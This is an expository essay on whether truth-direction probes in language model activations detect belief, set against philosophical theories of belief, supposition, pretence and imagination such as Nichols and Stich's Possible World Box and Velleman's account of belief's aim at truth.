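# Truth Directions in Language Models and the Difference Between Believing and Supposing

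## Believing, supposing and reading a network's activations

A truth direction is a pattern in the activations of a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Activations are the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes a sentence. Researchers have found that one weighted sum of these numbers tends to be high when the sentence is true and low when it is false, and that the same sum works across many subjects. Whether the sum measures what the model believes depends on what a belief is, and on whether anything in the model separates believing a claim from supposing it, imagining it or playing along with it. Philosophers studied that distinction in people long before language models existed.

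### One content, several attitudes

Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and "snow is white" and its German translation express the same one. An attitude is the stance somebody takes towards a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", for a subject, an attitude and a proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life". Somebody else can take a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fear or doubt.

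A person can believe, suppose, imagine or pretend that a cup is full, and the content is the same in each case. Someone who believes it regards it as true. Someone who supposes it takes it as given in order to see what follows, such as that carrying the cup upstairs will make a mess, and she may know that the cup is empty. Someone who imagines it represents the cup as full without any commitment about the real cup, and she need not form a mental picture. Someone who pretends it acts as if the cup were full, lifting it carefully and sipping at nothing. Pretence in this sense is conduct, while the other three are states of mind.

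Philosophers disagree about how supposing relates to imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) reports that Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft treat supposition as one kind of imagining, while others think imagining involves something more, such as imagery or emotion. Tamar Szabó Gendler points out that people resist imagining that something morally repugnant is right, yet can easily suppose it. This dispute matters little for what follows, which concerns how belief differs from both.

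Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they think and want, needs the distinction between believing and supposing. If a woman hears a noise at night and believes there is a burglar in the kitchen, she locks the bedroom door and phones the police. If she only imagines the same burglar in the same kitchen, her heart may beat faster, but she does not phone. Someone who knew only the content of her thought could not predict which she would do.

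The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science breaks the role of belief into what typically causes a belief, what the belief causes, and how it interacts with other states. Evidence produces beliefs, beliefs guide action together with desires, and people take them for granted when they reason. By contrast, the woman can imagine the burglar without hearing any noise from downstairs, and she does not plan her morning around a broken window. Gendler calls this quarantine, meaning that the effects of an imagined episode mostly stay inside it. Sometimes they extend beyond it, as when someone who has imagined a monster in the closet hesitates to open the door. Philosophers often use a metaphor for the whole role of belief, saying that a believed proposition is in the "belief box".

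### Why anyone doubts that networks have beliefs

Eliminative materialists hold that some or all of the mental states of folk psychology do not exist, roughly as demons turned out not to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued for this view in 1990 from how some neural networks store information. Folk psychology treats beliefs as separate items, so a woman's belief about a burglar can cause her to go to the phone while her belief about a cup has no effect. In a highly distributed network, they said, information is stored across the whole system, and no distinct part both represents a particular proposition and has its own effects. If human memory is like that, nothing in it could be a belief.

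Forster and Saidel soon replied that a sophisticated enough analysis can pick out causally relevant pieces of stored information. Dennett and Heil replied that folk psychology never required such separate pieces. Stich himself later developed, with Shaun Nichols, a theory of pretence that relies heavily on a belief box. More recently, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) found approximate symbolic structure across a wide range of networks. This weakens the view that information is spread so widely that no part of it stands for anything, although a symbol is not necessarily a belief.

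A truth direction looks like a better counterexample, because analysis can find it and it affects the model's output. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) recounts that Marks and Tegmark showed that language models represent truth as an approximately linear direction, and that Li and colleagues made models more truthful by intervening along it.

A truth direction answers less of the 1990 argument by Ramsey, Stich and Garon than it seems to, though. They wanted a distinct structure for each stored proposition. All statements share a single truth direction, so it doesn't show where or how the model stores the fact that Paris is in France. It might instead mark the attitude of belief, as something that all believed contents have in common.

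Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that an observer can predict how highly capable models will respond to new prompts using one hidden quantity, inferred from a model's outputs and interpreted as a degree of belief. Predictability broadly rises with capability. These results are a decent reason to keep using the word "belief". Because the method works from outputs, it does not identify what inside the network corresponds to this quantity.

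### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, each layer uses a mechanism called self-attention to add information from earlier tokens to a token's vector. For example, the vector for "sat" in "the cat sat" might then encode that "cat" is the subject. A further step refines the result and passes it to the next layer. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to assign a probability to every possible next token.

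An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Activations last only as long as the computation, while the weights, the numbers that hold what the network has learned, are fixed in training. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation at the end of a sentence is the first that can reflect the whole sentence. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token at each layer, or about 655,000 numbers per token.

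### A probe in two dimensions

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads some property off an activation. It computes a score,

score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means: multiply each number in h by its matching weight and add up the results. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then squeezes the score s into a probability between 0 and 1. To train a truth probe, a researcher feeds the model sentences labelled true or false and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can.

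Suppose activations had only two numbers, and that training produced w = (1, −1) and b = 1. The values below are invented.

| Sentence | Activation h | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2) | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Ice is frozen water | (5, 5) | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 0.73 |
| Ice is frozen milk | (3, 5) | 3 − 5 + 1 = −1 | 0.27 |
| Paris is in Spain | (1, 4) | 1 − 4 + 1 = −2 | 0.12 |

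The weighted sum separates the true sentences from the false ones in all four cases, and the arrow (1, −1) is the truth direction of this tiny model. Neither number is enough by itself, because one true sentence and one false sentence share a first number of 3, and one of each share a second number of 5.

A common shortcut skips the training and subtracts the average false activation from the average true one, which here gives (4, 3.5) − (2, 4.5) = (2, −1). This arrow points in a different direction but still separates the four sentences. The shortcut uses only the two averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains, whereas a trained probe uses every example and can find a better separation when the averages are misleading. A model's truth direction therefore depends somewhat on how it was found.

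Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so it is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for random guessing. If we add a fifth sentence to the table, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", with activation (2, 1.5) and so a score of 1.5, we have two true sentences and three false ones, which makes six true-false pairs. The probe gets one pair wrong, because the Sydney sentence scores higher than the true sentence about frozen water, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

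An AUROC of 0 means that every false sentence outscores every true one, so the direction separates the classes perfectly but points from true to false. Changing b does not affect the AUROC. If b rises from 1 to 10, the probe labels all five sentences true, but the AUROC stays at 0.83 because the ranking is the same. Likewise, the AUROC would not change if some context raised every score by the same amount.

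### From reading to steering

A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with a network that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. But perhaps the activations held only the list of moves, and the probes had learned enough of the rules to compute the board from the moves.

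Researchers can find out by changing the activation and watching what the network does. In steering, a researcher replaces h with h + αv, where v is a direction and α sets how far to move along it. In the toy model, "Paris is in Spain" is at (1, 4). Adding twice the truth direction gives (1, 4) + 2 × (1, −1) = (3, 2), the activation for "Paris is in France". The test is to run the remaining layers on the altered numbers and see whether the model now answers questions as though Paris were in Spain. The probe's score also rises from −2 to 2, but this follows from the arithmetic and proves nothing about what the network does. The Othello network passed a similar test. When researchers edited a tile's colour in its activations, it produced moves that suited the edited board.

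Steering has worked less well in other networks. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that methods of this kind could not correct a language model's errors even though its internal representations were near-perfect. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well steering will work.

### Contents and attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should explain AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions. These tools are a beginning for that programme. The attitudes he wants to read off include supposition, belief, desire, intention and credence (degree of belief). His example of supposition is supposing that it is raining today in order to conclude that, if it is raining, the match will be cancelled. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's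 attitudes. A chess program's log might list winning as a goal, and then a judgement, with credence 0.8, that a certain queen move will win.

Each entry in such a log must record an attitude as well as a content. A system might represent the proposition that some group of people is unsuccessful, and it matters a great deal whether that is a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers allows that "belief" may be a loaded word for a machine, and he accepts simpler counterparts that do not require a mind.

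A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), gives a reason to doubt that there is always a single log of an agent's attitudes to recover. If an agent's attitudes are just those that the best interpretation of it assigns, then several incompatible sets of attitudes may fit equally well, even after the interpreter accounts for the agent's internal organisation. The objection has force only for people who accept that theory, since those who think a belief is an inner state with its own causal role can look for that state.

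Truth probes are the obvious way to look for belief in a network's activations. Chalmers grants that probing applies to belief-like attitudes, but doubts that it extends easily to goals. Probing for belief is also difficult, starting with the training data. The researcher labels each sentence by whether it is true, which is a fact about its content. No sentence appears both as something the model believes and as something it supposes, so the data don't vary the model's attitude.

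A belief box sorts contents by a person's attitude to them. It includes falsehoods she believes, such as the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and leaves out truths she has never heard of or is merely supposing. For a well-informed model and a list of simple facts, sorting by belief and sorting by truth give nearly the same result, since what the model believes about Paris and ice will mostly be true. A probe can therefore score perfectly in training whether it detects belief or truth.

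Supposition can help test whether the direction marks belief. We can add "Suppose that Paris is in Spain" to the start of the toy model's input and read the activation when the sentence "Paris is in Spain" appears again. If the activation moves from (1, 4) to (3, 2), with a score of 2, the direction marks something that supposing shares with believing, perhaps being treated as true for present purposes, so it can't be what distinguishes the two. If the activation stays at (1, 4), with a score of −2, the direction behaves as a marker of belief should. But a mechanism that compared contents with stored facts would give the same result, regardless of whether the model was asserting those contents, supposing them or telling a story.

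## The belief box and the Possible World Box in Nichols and Stich's theory

A mark of belief and a comparison with stored facts can give the same reading on a single sentence, so to tell them apart we need an account of what else a belief box does. Nichols and Stich developed one of the most influential accounts in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, to explain how a child can pretend to phone her father with a banana without coming to think that bananas are telephones. A shorter version appeared in the journal *Cognition* in 2000, and they kept the theory in their 2003 book *Mindreading*, which gives imagination a central role in understanding other people.

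Nichols and Stich's evidence was informal. They used published observations of children, and they interviewed ten college students after asking them to act out scenes such as being a train or dining in a fancy restaurant. They admitted that such data could not support any statistics. The examples are more useful for showing what a theory of pretence has to explain than for confirming theirs.

### What a box is

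Nichols and Stich start from the common-sense view that the mind contains beliefs and desires, which differ in what causes them and in what they do. Perception causes some beliefs directly, and people infer others from beliefs they already have. Systems that monitor the body cause some desires, such as the desire to drink. Practical reasoning produces further desires, such as a thirsty person's desire to go to the kitchen. It also determines which desires a person acts on.

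Putting a class of states in a box means claiming that they share an important cluster of causal properties that other states lack. It doesn't imply anything about where they are in the brain, and states in the same box can still differ in systematic ways. Someone believes that Socrates was an Athenian if she has a representation with that content, stored in the way that makes it function as a belief. Someone who wants sunshine tomorrow has a representation with the content "It will be sunny tomorrow", stored in the way that makes it function as a desire. The representations don't have to resemble sentences.

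The Possible World Box holds a third class of mental states, alongside beliefs and desires. It is a workspace where the mind builds and temporarily keeps a description of how things would be if some assumption were true, whether or not the person believes the assumption or wants it to be true. The world described does not have to be possible, since a person can suppose that there is a greatest prime number. Nichols and Stich suspect that people also use this workspace to plan for contingencies and reason about hypothetical situations, and that it may have evolved for these purposes, so their theory covers supposition as well as games of pretend.

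### The tea party

The psychologist Alan Leslie had children "fill" two toy cups from a bottle at a pretend tea party. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Langland-Hassan (2012) reports in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief* that all ten two-year-olds in the experiment picked the cup that had been turned over as the empty one, although both cups had been empty the whole time.

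The table gives a simplified version of the theory's account of one child playing the game. It leaves out the beliefs she forms about what people's hands are doing.

| Step | Belief Box | Possible World Box |
|---|---|---|
| The premise goes in | We are not having a tea party. Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. | We are having a tea party. |
| Beliefs are copied across | No change | We are having a tea party. We are not having a tea party. Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. |
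| The UpDater removes conflicts | No change | We are having a tea party. Both cups are empty. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. |
| The child "pours" | No change | We are having a tea party. Both cups are full. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. |
| The experimenter upturns the green cup | No change | We are having a tea party. The green cup is empty. The blue cup is full. Liquid falls out of an upturned cup. |

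Almost nothing follows from the premise "We are having a tea party" without some knowledge of cups and tea, which the child gets from her beliefs. But if all her beliefs entered the workspace unaltered, some would contradict the premise, so Nichols and Stich add a mechanism they call the UpDater, which changes or removes whatever conflicts with the premise there.

Nichols and Stich argue that the mind needs the UpDater anyway, to revise beliefs when it learns something new. When Stich heard in his doctor's office that President Kennedy had been killed, a large number of his beliefs had to change at once. In pretence, the premise takes the place of the new belief. Nobody knows how people make these changes so quickly. Cognitive scientists call the problem of working out which beliefs a new fact affects the frame problem. Nichols and Stich acknowledge that they have no solution, so "UpDater"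 names the task without explaining how the mind does it. They also offer a variant in which only relevant and compatible beliefs enter the Possible World Box, and the child gives the same answer under both versions.

The inference mechanism then infers from the upturned cup that the cup is empty, just as it would with real tea. "The green cup is empty" is now in both boxes. The child believes it because nobody ever put anything in the cup, and it holds in the game because the pretend tea fell out. If the experimenter "refilled" the green cup, the entry in the Possible World Box would change, but the belief would stay the same. So a person can pretend something that is true and that she also believes.

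Many details don't follow from anything in the table, such as whether the tea has sugar in it. In the restaurant scene, one student ordered chicken pasta without pepper because of an allergy she later said she had made up. Another, playing a waiter, brought out a two-handed sword for the lamb chops and beheaded a customer with it. Stored knowledge of how restaurant meals usually go, which psychologists call a script, leaves most of this open. Nichols and Stich propose a further mechanism, the Script Elaborator, to fill in the rest, but as Langland-Hassan remarks, it is little more than a placeholder for an explanation.

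### One code, two boxes

In a fast-food scene, a student playing the cashier charged $4.85, took $20 in play money and gave $15.15 in change. She did the same arithmetic she would have done with real money. The theory explains this with the single-code hypothesis, which holds that representations in the two boxes have the same format. Whatever gives a belief its content also gives a pretended claim its content, and any process that works on both boxes treats beliefs and pretended claims alike.

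In *Pretense and imagination*, Liao and Gendler (2011) trace the idea to Leslie. He saw that if pretence used its own code, it would be much harder to explain how children bring their general knowledge into a game.

Nichols and Stich present the single code as an attractive possibility, but they allow that the mind may treat the two boxes differently. The psychologist Ziva Kunda found that heavy caffeine users were much less likely than light users to believe evidence that caffeine is harmful. People may have less at stake when they only imagine that caffeine is harmful. If so, the UpDater would be less biased when it updates suppositions than when it updates beliefs.

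The separation between the boxes explains quarantine. A student who pretends that there is a burglar in the basement never puts that claim in her Belief Box, so she has no belief to remove when the game ends. Robert Gordon and John Barker had described pretenders as adding the premise to their existing store of beliefs. Read literally, this would mean that the student believes in the burglar, even after the game. She would also still believe that the basement is empty, so her beliefs would contradict each other.

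Gordon and Barker could avoid this by marking the premise so that the mind does not treat it as a real belief. But Nichols and Stich argue that this would only restate their own theory. Being in a different box just means having different causes and effects, so if marked representations have systematically different effects from unmarked ones, they are in a different box.

The developmental psychologist Josef Perner suggested that the mind marks a pretend scenario as hypothetical, much as it might mark a memory as past. If this means that beliefs and pretences are about different situations, it is hard to reconcile with a case in which Bill believes that the earth is flat and Sue pretends that it is. Bill and Sue seem to represent the same situation, and the difference lies in what the representation does in each of them. Nichols and Stich conclude that the mark has to change how the representation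 functions, and that if it does, the content doesn't need to differ as well.

Pretence does have some effects outside the game. People remember what they pretended, so they form true beliefs about it. Alison Gopnik and Virginia Slaughter found that three- and four-year-olds had no trouble recalling their past pretences, although most of the three-year-olds could not report their own earlier false beliefs. Pretence can also affect emotions. In one recorded conversation, a four-year-old boy refuses to pretend that a monster is coming because it would be "too scary". Nichols and Stich suspect that emotional systems respond to both the belief box and the Possible World Box. If they are right, fear of a monster is poor evidence that someone believes in it.

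### From pretending to acting

So far the theory explains how somebody can imagine a world different from the real one. It does not explain why anyone would walk around making jerky movements and saying "Chugga chugga, choo choo". Nichols and Stich answer that the person really wants to behave roughly as a train does in the scenario she has imagined. To do that she needs to know what a train would do, and this knowledge comes from the Possible World Box in the form of conditional beliefs:

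If p were true, then q₁, q₂, … and qₙ would (or might) be true as well.

Here p is the premise and the q's are the other claims in the workspace. The conditional is an ordinary belief. Someone can believe that if she were a train, she would make chugging noises, without believing that she is a train. This belief and the desire to act like a train together produce action in the usual way.

Gregory Currie and others have proposed that pretenders have pretend desires as well as pretend beliefs. On that view, a child playing with mud pies has a pretend desire to eat a pie. But if pretend states work much like real ones, that desire and the pretend belief that the mud is a pie should lead the child to eat the mud, which children seldom do. People can also easily pretend to be dead cats, which have no desires to copy. A real desire to act somewhat like a person eating a pie, or like a dead cat,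 avoids both problems. Other desires, such as not wanting a mouthful of mud, can override it, and the pretender can have it even though a dead cat has no desires.

The same reasoning explains what one student did when asked to pretend that she was alone at night and heard a suspicious noise in the basement. She picked up a working telephone and dialled 911, the American emergency number, but took precautions so that the call would not go through. (In another passage, Nichols and Stich describe her as touching the three buttons without pressing them.) She believed throughout that there was no burglar. She also believed that she would call the police if there were one, and she wanted to act this out without police arriving.

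A woman who believed in the burglar would also have reached for the phone, so an observer who saw only that the student started to dial would have thought she believed in it too. Her precautions distinguish her from someone who did. This is an anecdote about one person, and the rival theories can also explain it.

### Whether a pretender needs the concept of pretending

Leslie was the first to stress quarantine, and his account of it is nearly the same as Nichols and Stich's. He holds that the mind copies ordinary representations and "decouples" the copies, so that they lose their normal causes and effects. He writes the decoupled copies in quotation marks. He then adds a concept, PRETEND, which links the copy to a person. When a child watches her mother talk into a banana, she forms a representation such as *Mother PRETENDS of this banana that "it is a telephone"*. Leslie calls this a metarepresentation.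 He thinks people use one whenever they pretend, and he rejects a separate pretence box.

The main argument for the extra concept is that children need it to recognise pretence in other people. Friedman and Leslie (2007), in *The conceptual underpinnings of pretense*, say that children understand other people's pretending as early as they pretend themselves, typically between 18 and 24 months. An animal can be a dog without having the concept of a dog, but recognising a dog requires that concept. They argue that a child who can tell that her mother is pretending must likewise have the concept of pretending, and that if both abilities depend on this concept, it explains why they appear together.

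Nichols and Stich reply that a child can pretend without having the concept of pretending, just as she can want water without having the concept of wanting. To join in with her mother, she only has to notice that her mother's behaviour would make sense if the banana were a telephone. Friedman and Leslie show that this description also covers behaviour that isn't pretence. A mother's drawing with charcoal would make sense if the charcoal were a crayon, but children don't take her to be pretending. The description also leaves out clear cases of pretence. A girl who pretends that a pencil is a car may push it along the table and say "vroom", which wouldn't make sense as a way to treat a real car.

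Stich and Tarzia (2015), in *The pretense debate*, concede both objections. In their revised theory, a pretender creates events that noticeably resemble, in some respects, the events described in her Possible World Box. A child can tell from winks, exaggerated gestures and an odd tone of voice that a game is under way, and she tries out premises in her own Possible World Box until one fits what she sees. Stich and Tarzia object in turn that the concept PRETEND doesn't explain why a mother holds the banana to her ear rather than pointing it at her daughter and saying "Bang!"

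The two sides hardly dispute the belief box itself, since both accept that the representations behind pretence have a different causal role from beliefs. Leslie's metarepresentations illustrate how a proposition can be part of what someone believes without itself being believed. For example, a child can believe that her mother is pretending that the banana is a telephone without believing that the banana is a telephone.

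### Whether beliefs and desires are enough

Langland-Hassan offers a more radical alternative, in which pretending and imagining require only beliefs and desires. In his version of the tea party, the child sees knowing looks and exaggerated movements, comes to believe that a game has started in which people act as if they were at a tea party, and wants to play. When the experimenter "pours", she infers that if he had poured tea into both cups, both would now be full. When he upturns the green one, she remembers that liquid spills out of upturned cups and infers that if the cups had been full, the green one would now be empty. She concludes that she should act as if the green cup is empty and the other is full.

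In this story, she never represents "The blue cup is full" as a claim by itself. It occurs only inside longer claims that she believes. None of these contradicts her belief that the cup is empty, so she has nothing to quarantine.

He also argues that the Possible World Box is either unnecessary or useless. Suppose someone wonders what would happen if the Chicago Cubs won the World Series. If she already has beliefs about what happens when teams win, such as that cities hold parades and stores sell new shirts, she can use them without first representing a Cubs victory. If she has no such beliefs, representing the victory won't help, because the box contains only the premise and copies of her beliefs.

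This shows that the workspace adds no knowledge, but Nichols and Stich never said that it did. In their theory, the knowledge comes from the Belief Box, and the person combines it with the premise in the workspace. Some of the work they gave to the UpDater also still has to be done. The child in Langland-Hassan's story has to set aside her belief that the cups are empty while she works out what would happen to full ones. He acknowledges that keeping track of what matters is difficult, but says that all reasoning requires it. For example, someone who hears that Bob is at the airport will infer that he is travelling unless they remember that he works there.

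Evidence from autism is relevant but inconclusive. Autistic children tend to have difficulty both with pretend play and with working out what other people think. A workspace used for both would explain why these difficulties go together. Stich and Tarzia think that a theory with only beliefs and desires will struggle to explain this, but they do not argue the point in detail, and Liao and Gendler report several competing explanations.

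The other line of argument concerns emotion. In *Commentary by Jonathan Gilmore on Explaining Imagination*, Gilmore discusses a later book by Langland-Hassan and asks how beliefs about a novel could explain a reader's pity for its heroine, Lily Bart. Such beliefs could explain why the reader is unhappy that the novel has such a plot, but the reader's pity is for Lily herself. Gilmore acknowledges that Langland-Hassan has a response.

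On both theories, the child at the tea party believes that the blue cup is empty and does not believe that it is full. The theories differ on whether "The blue cup is full" ever occurs on its own in her mind or only as part of a longer claim, and pointing at cups cannot settle that question.

### Immersion

Both theories sharply distinguish what the child believes from what she doesn't. Schellenberg (2013), in *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion*, doubts that the distinction is always sharp and argues that imagining and believing are on a continuum. She takes a belief to be, at a minimum, a state of taking something to be true. Her evidence is immersion, in which someone absorbed in imagining that she is a talented wizard may start to take it to be true. The imaginer's state then loses some of the causal roles typical of imagining and gains some typical of belief, so it falls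 between the two.

*The Imagination Box* (Liao and Doggett, 2014) illustrates immersion with Jim Carrey, who played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. According to Kaufman's friend Bob Zmuda, Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of shooting. If it is hard to say whether Carrey believed that he was Kaufman or was still imagining it, one explanation is that he was in an intermediate state. A continuum between imagining and believing might also explain how people slip into immersion without noticing, as they might fail to notice a tone that rises very slowly.

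Liao and Doggett do not think immersion supports the continuum. Their example is a mother who reluctantly joins her daughter's game of cops and robbers and gradually gets carried away. At first she *believes* that she is a mother pretending to be a cop, and by the end she *imagines* that she is a cop, but she never believes that she is one. Both the attitude and the content have changed, so a continuum of attitudes would not be enough to explain the shift. If Carrey had answered "Andy Kaufman" when asked who he was, he might have been answering a question about his role.

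That is a good reason not to rely on what people say in character, but it does not rule out intermediate states. A box is a cluster of causal properties, and a state can have some of them without the rest. Liao and Doggett themselves accept that borderline cases are fairly common. One symptom of belief is therefore not enough to show that a state belongs in the Belief Box, especially if imagining can produce the same symptom, as it can with fear or a spoken answer.

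### What the theory requires of a belief box

A belief box does not have to be in one place, and a mark on some of the representations would serve as well as a container. What matters is how the contents get in and what they do. The theory requires the following:

- The box sorts contents by the person's attitude to them, not by whether they are true.
- Perception, inference and other people's reports put contents into the box, and new information can remove them. (Some philosophers treat this regulation for truth as what makes a state a belief.) Deciding to suppose something does not put it in.
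- A belief stays in the box while the person supposes the opposite. The child who points to the blue cup as the full one still believes that it is empty.
- Beliefs are available for reasoning about a supposition, but the premise and its consequences do not become beliefs in return. The person may come to believe claims that contain them, such as "If there were a burglar, I would call the police" or "I pretended that the banana was a telephone".
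- If there is a single code, the same inference processes work on beliefs and suppositions. Drawing the right conclusions from a claim is then no sign that the claim is in the box.
- Beliefs combine with desires to guide action. A supposition affects what a person does through her beliefs about what would follow from it and her desire to act it out, so she can dial 911 and still make sure that nobody answers.

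## Regulation for truth as the mark of belief

In Nichols and Stich's theory, what a person imagines affects her behaviour only through her beliefs and desires. The philosopher J. David Velleman denied this in "On the Aim of Belief" (2000), arguing that imagining can move people to act in the same way as believing. He therefore distinguished belief from imagining by how a mind forms, revises and drops beliefs, because those processes respond to whether the belief is true.

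### Treating a claim as true

Velleman took the slogan that beliefs aim at truth from the philosopher Bernard Williams and considered several readings of it, which the Harvard course handout *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011) summarizes. Saying that believing something means believing it to be true doesn't distinguish belief from wishing, because wishing for something also means wishing it to be true. A better reading is that a believer regards the claim as true, while someone who wishes for it regards it as something to make true. This separates belief from desire, but not from supposition or imagining, which also involve regarding a claim as true. Velleman called all such attitudes "acceptance."

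Velleman defined accepting p as being disposed to behave in ways that would satisfy one's desires or wishes if p were true. In his main example, a child imagines that she is an elephant next to a pail of water. She wishes to drink, so she moves her arms, which serve as her trunk, towards a chair that serves as the pail. Nichols and Stich would say that she believes an elephant would do this and wants to behave like one. Velleman thought this account made her "depressingly unchildlike", since she would be putting on a performance without entering into the fiction. He also thought it got child development wrong, because children have a weaker grip than adults on the difference between fact and fiction, yet are usually better at pretending.

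Adults can behave like this outside games. Hume described a man in a metal cage hanging at a great height, who clings to the bars although he knows the cage is secure. According to Velleman, he clings because he imagines falling and desires not to fall.

But when a roomful of adults imagine that there is a bear on the table, nobody runs. Velleman replied that they also believe there is no bear, and that this belief counteracts the imagining. The handout points out that this reply threatens his own example. If the adults' belief can counteract the imagined bear, the child's belief that she has no trunk should counteract the imagined trunk, and she should sit still. O'Brien, in *Imagination and the Motivational View of Belief*, objects that "behaving as if p were true" is too loose a description to pick out a single role in motivation, so a belief and an imagining could both fit it and still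 work differently. A 2026 conference paper, *Pretence, imagination and the motivation of (social and collective) action*, remarks that what motivates pretence is still not well understood.

Velleman's cases give another reason not to infer a belief from a single piece of behaviour, though they do not prove that believing and imagining have identical effects.

### What keeps a belief in place

Velleman proposes that to believe p is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. Sometimes this aim is an intention, as when a detective tries to work out who committed a murder. Much more often, a cognitive system controls what the person accepts without any intention on her part. Natural selection or education has designed this system to make her accept only truths. For example, when she sees rain through the window, she believes that it is raining without having set out to get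 anything right.

The system can fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* places belief between imagining and knowledge in its relation to truth. If it is dry in Paris, nobody can know that it is raining there, but people can believe it. They can also imagine it, whatever they think the weather is.

Williams used belief's link with truth to explain why people cannot believe things at will. In a 1973 passage quoted in Owens (2003), *Does Belief Have an Aim?*, he argued that if someone could knowingly give herself a belief whether or not it was true, it is unclear how she could seriously think of it beforehand as a belief, since a belief is supposed to represent the truth. For example, a man who would gain confidence from believing he was a foot taller cannot acquire the belief by thinking about this benefit, although he can imagine being a foot taller whenever he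 likes.

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, connect this with a feature of belief they call transparency. When someone asks herself whether to believe p, that question gives way to the question whether p. Their example is a president's statement that Iraq is harbouring weapons of mass destruction. A listener who wonders whether to believe it can settle the matter only by considering whether Iraq has the weapons. Supposing is different, because a general might suppose that Iraq has them in order to plan for the worst, whatever he thinks of the evidence.

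Pascal's wager recommends belief in God for its benefits, so it looks like a counterexample. Shah and Velleman reply that the wager could not by itself make somebody believe, and could at most persuade her to take steps towards believing, such as going to Mass, as Pascal suggested.

Shah and Velleman argue that regulation for truth can't by itself explain transparency, because wishful thinking can influence beliefs. If regulation had to exclude every influence except evidence, it would explain why only truth counts when people deliberate about what to believe, but wishful beliefs would not qualify as beliefs. A weaker standard of regulation would include them, but it wouldn't explain why a person who is deliberating can't openly count her wishes as reasons.

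They therefore require only weak regulation and add a standard of correctness. Anyone who thinks of a state as a belief takes it to be correct if and only if it is true. She applies this standard when she asks what to believe, but she can also form beliefs without asking. Toddlers and animals can have beliefs even though they have no concept of belief and apply no standards.

### Wishes, proofs and accurate imaginings

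A father may believe that his son is innocent mainly because he cannot bear the alternative. His belief is badly regulated for truth, but he would probably still seize on an alibi and be shaken by a confession. Shah and Velleman require no more responsiveness than that for belief.

Some religious and political convictions, and some delusions, hardly seem to respond to evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three reactions. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs do not have to respond to evidence, and others that these convictions are a different kind of state. Defenders of regulation can say that the convictions are responsive to evidence but that something else, such as the person's need to protect her self-image, masks this. That may be right in many cases, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds no response to evidence can always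 suspect that something is masking it.

Unlike the father's belief, a supposition in a proof is under strict control, but it is not a belief. To prove that there is no greatest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one. She multiplies together all the primes up to it and adds 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor that is not among them. This contradicts the supposition, so she drops it.

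Logic constrains the mathematician at every step, but only through what follows from her supposition, whether or not it is true. She probably knew from the start that it was false, and this gave her no reason to abandon it. As Shah and Velleman put it, people keep an assumption for as long as it serves the purpose of the argument. Someone who really believed in a greatest prime would also give up the claim at the end of the proof, so seeing a person drop it then would not show whether she had believed it or only supposed it. But if a colleague interrupted halfway through with a different proof that there is no greatest prime, the believer would have to change her mind, while the mathematician could carry on with her argument.

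Hypotheses are harder to classify. Someone adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She thinks this is the sum but says she won't believe it until she has checked. According to Shah and Velleman, she holds it as a hypothesis, and it isn't incorrect to hold a false hypothesis while testing it. They also describe a man who says he believes his cough is nothing serious. He seeks no treatment and goes out in the cold lightly dressed, but he keeps taking his temperature and reading about lung cancer. Although he acts on the assumption that he is well, his constant checking is a reason to doubt that he believes it.

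The most awkward case for Velleman is one the handout credits to Rosen. A history teacher tells a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student intends to imagine only what is true, and this intention controls what she imagines. Her imagining has the aim that was supposed to be special to belief, but it is still imagining. Velleman could answer that she is only forming mental pictures and not regarding any claim as true. This answer seems less convincing if she imagines the battle as a story in words.

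*Distinguishing Belief and Imagination* (Sinhababu, 2013) offers similar cases. While away at a conference, Sinhababu can imagine events in his department that he knows are taking place. He then believes and imagines the same thing, and a rule against imagining falsehoods would not turn the imagining into a second belief. In another case, a woman called Vera resolves never even to assume anything false. While trying to refute a position, she gets carried away and assumes that it is true. She has broken her rule, but she never believed the position.

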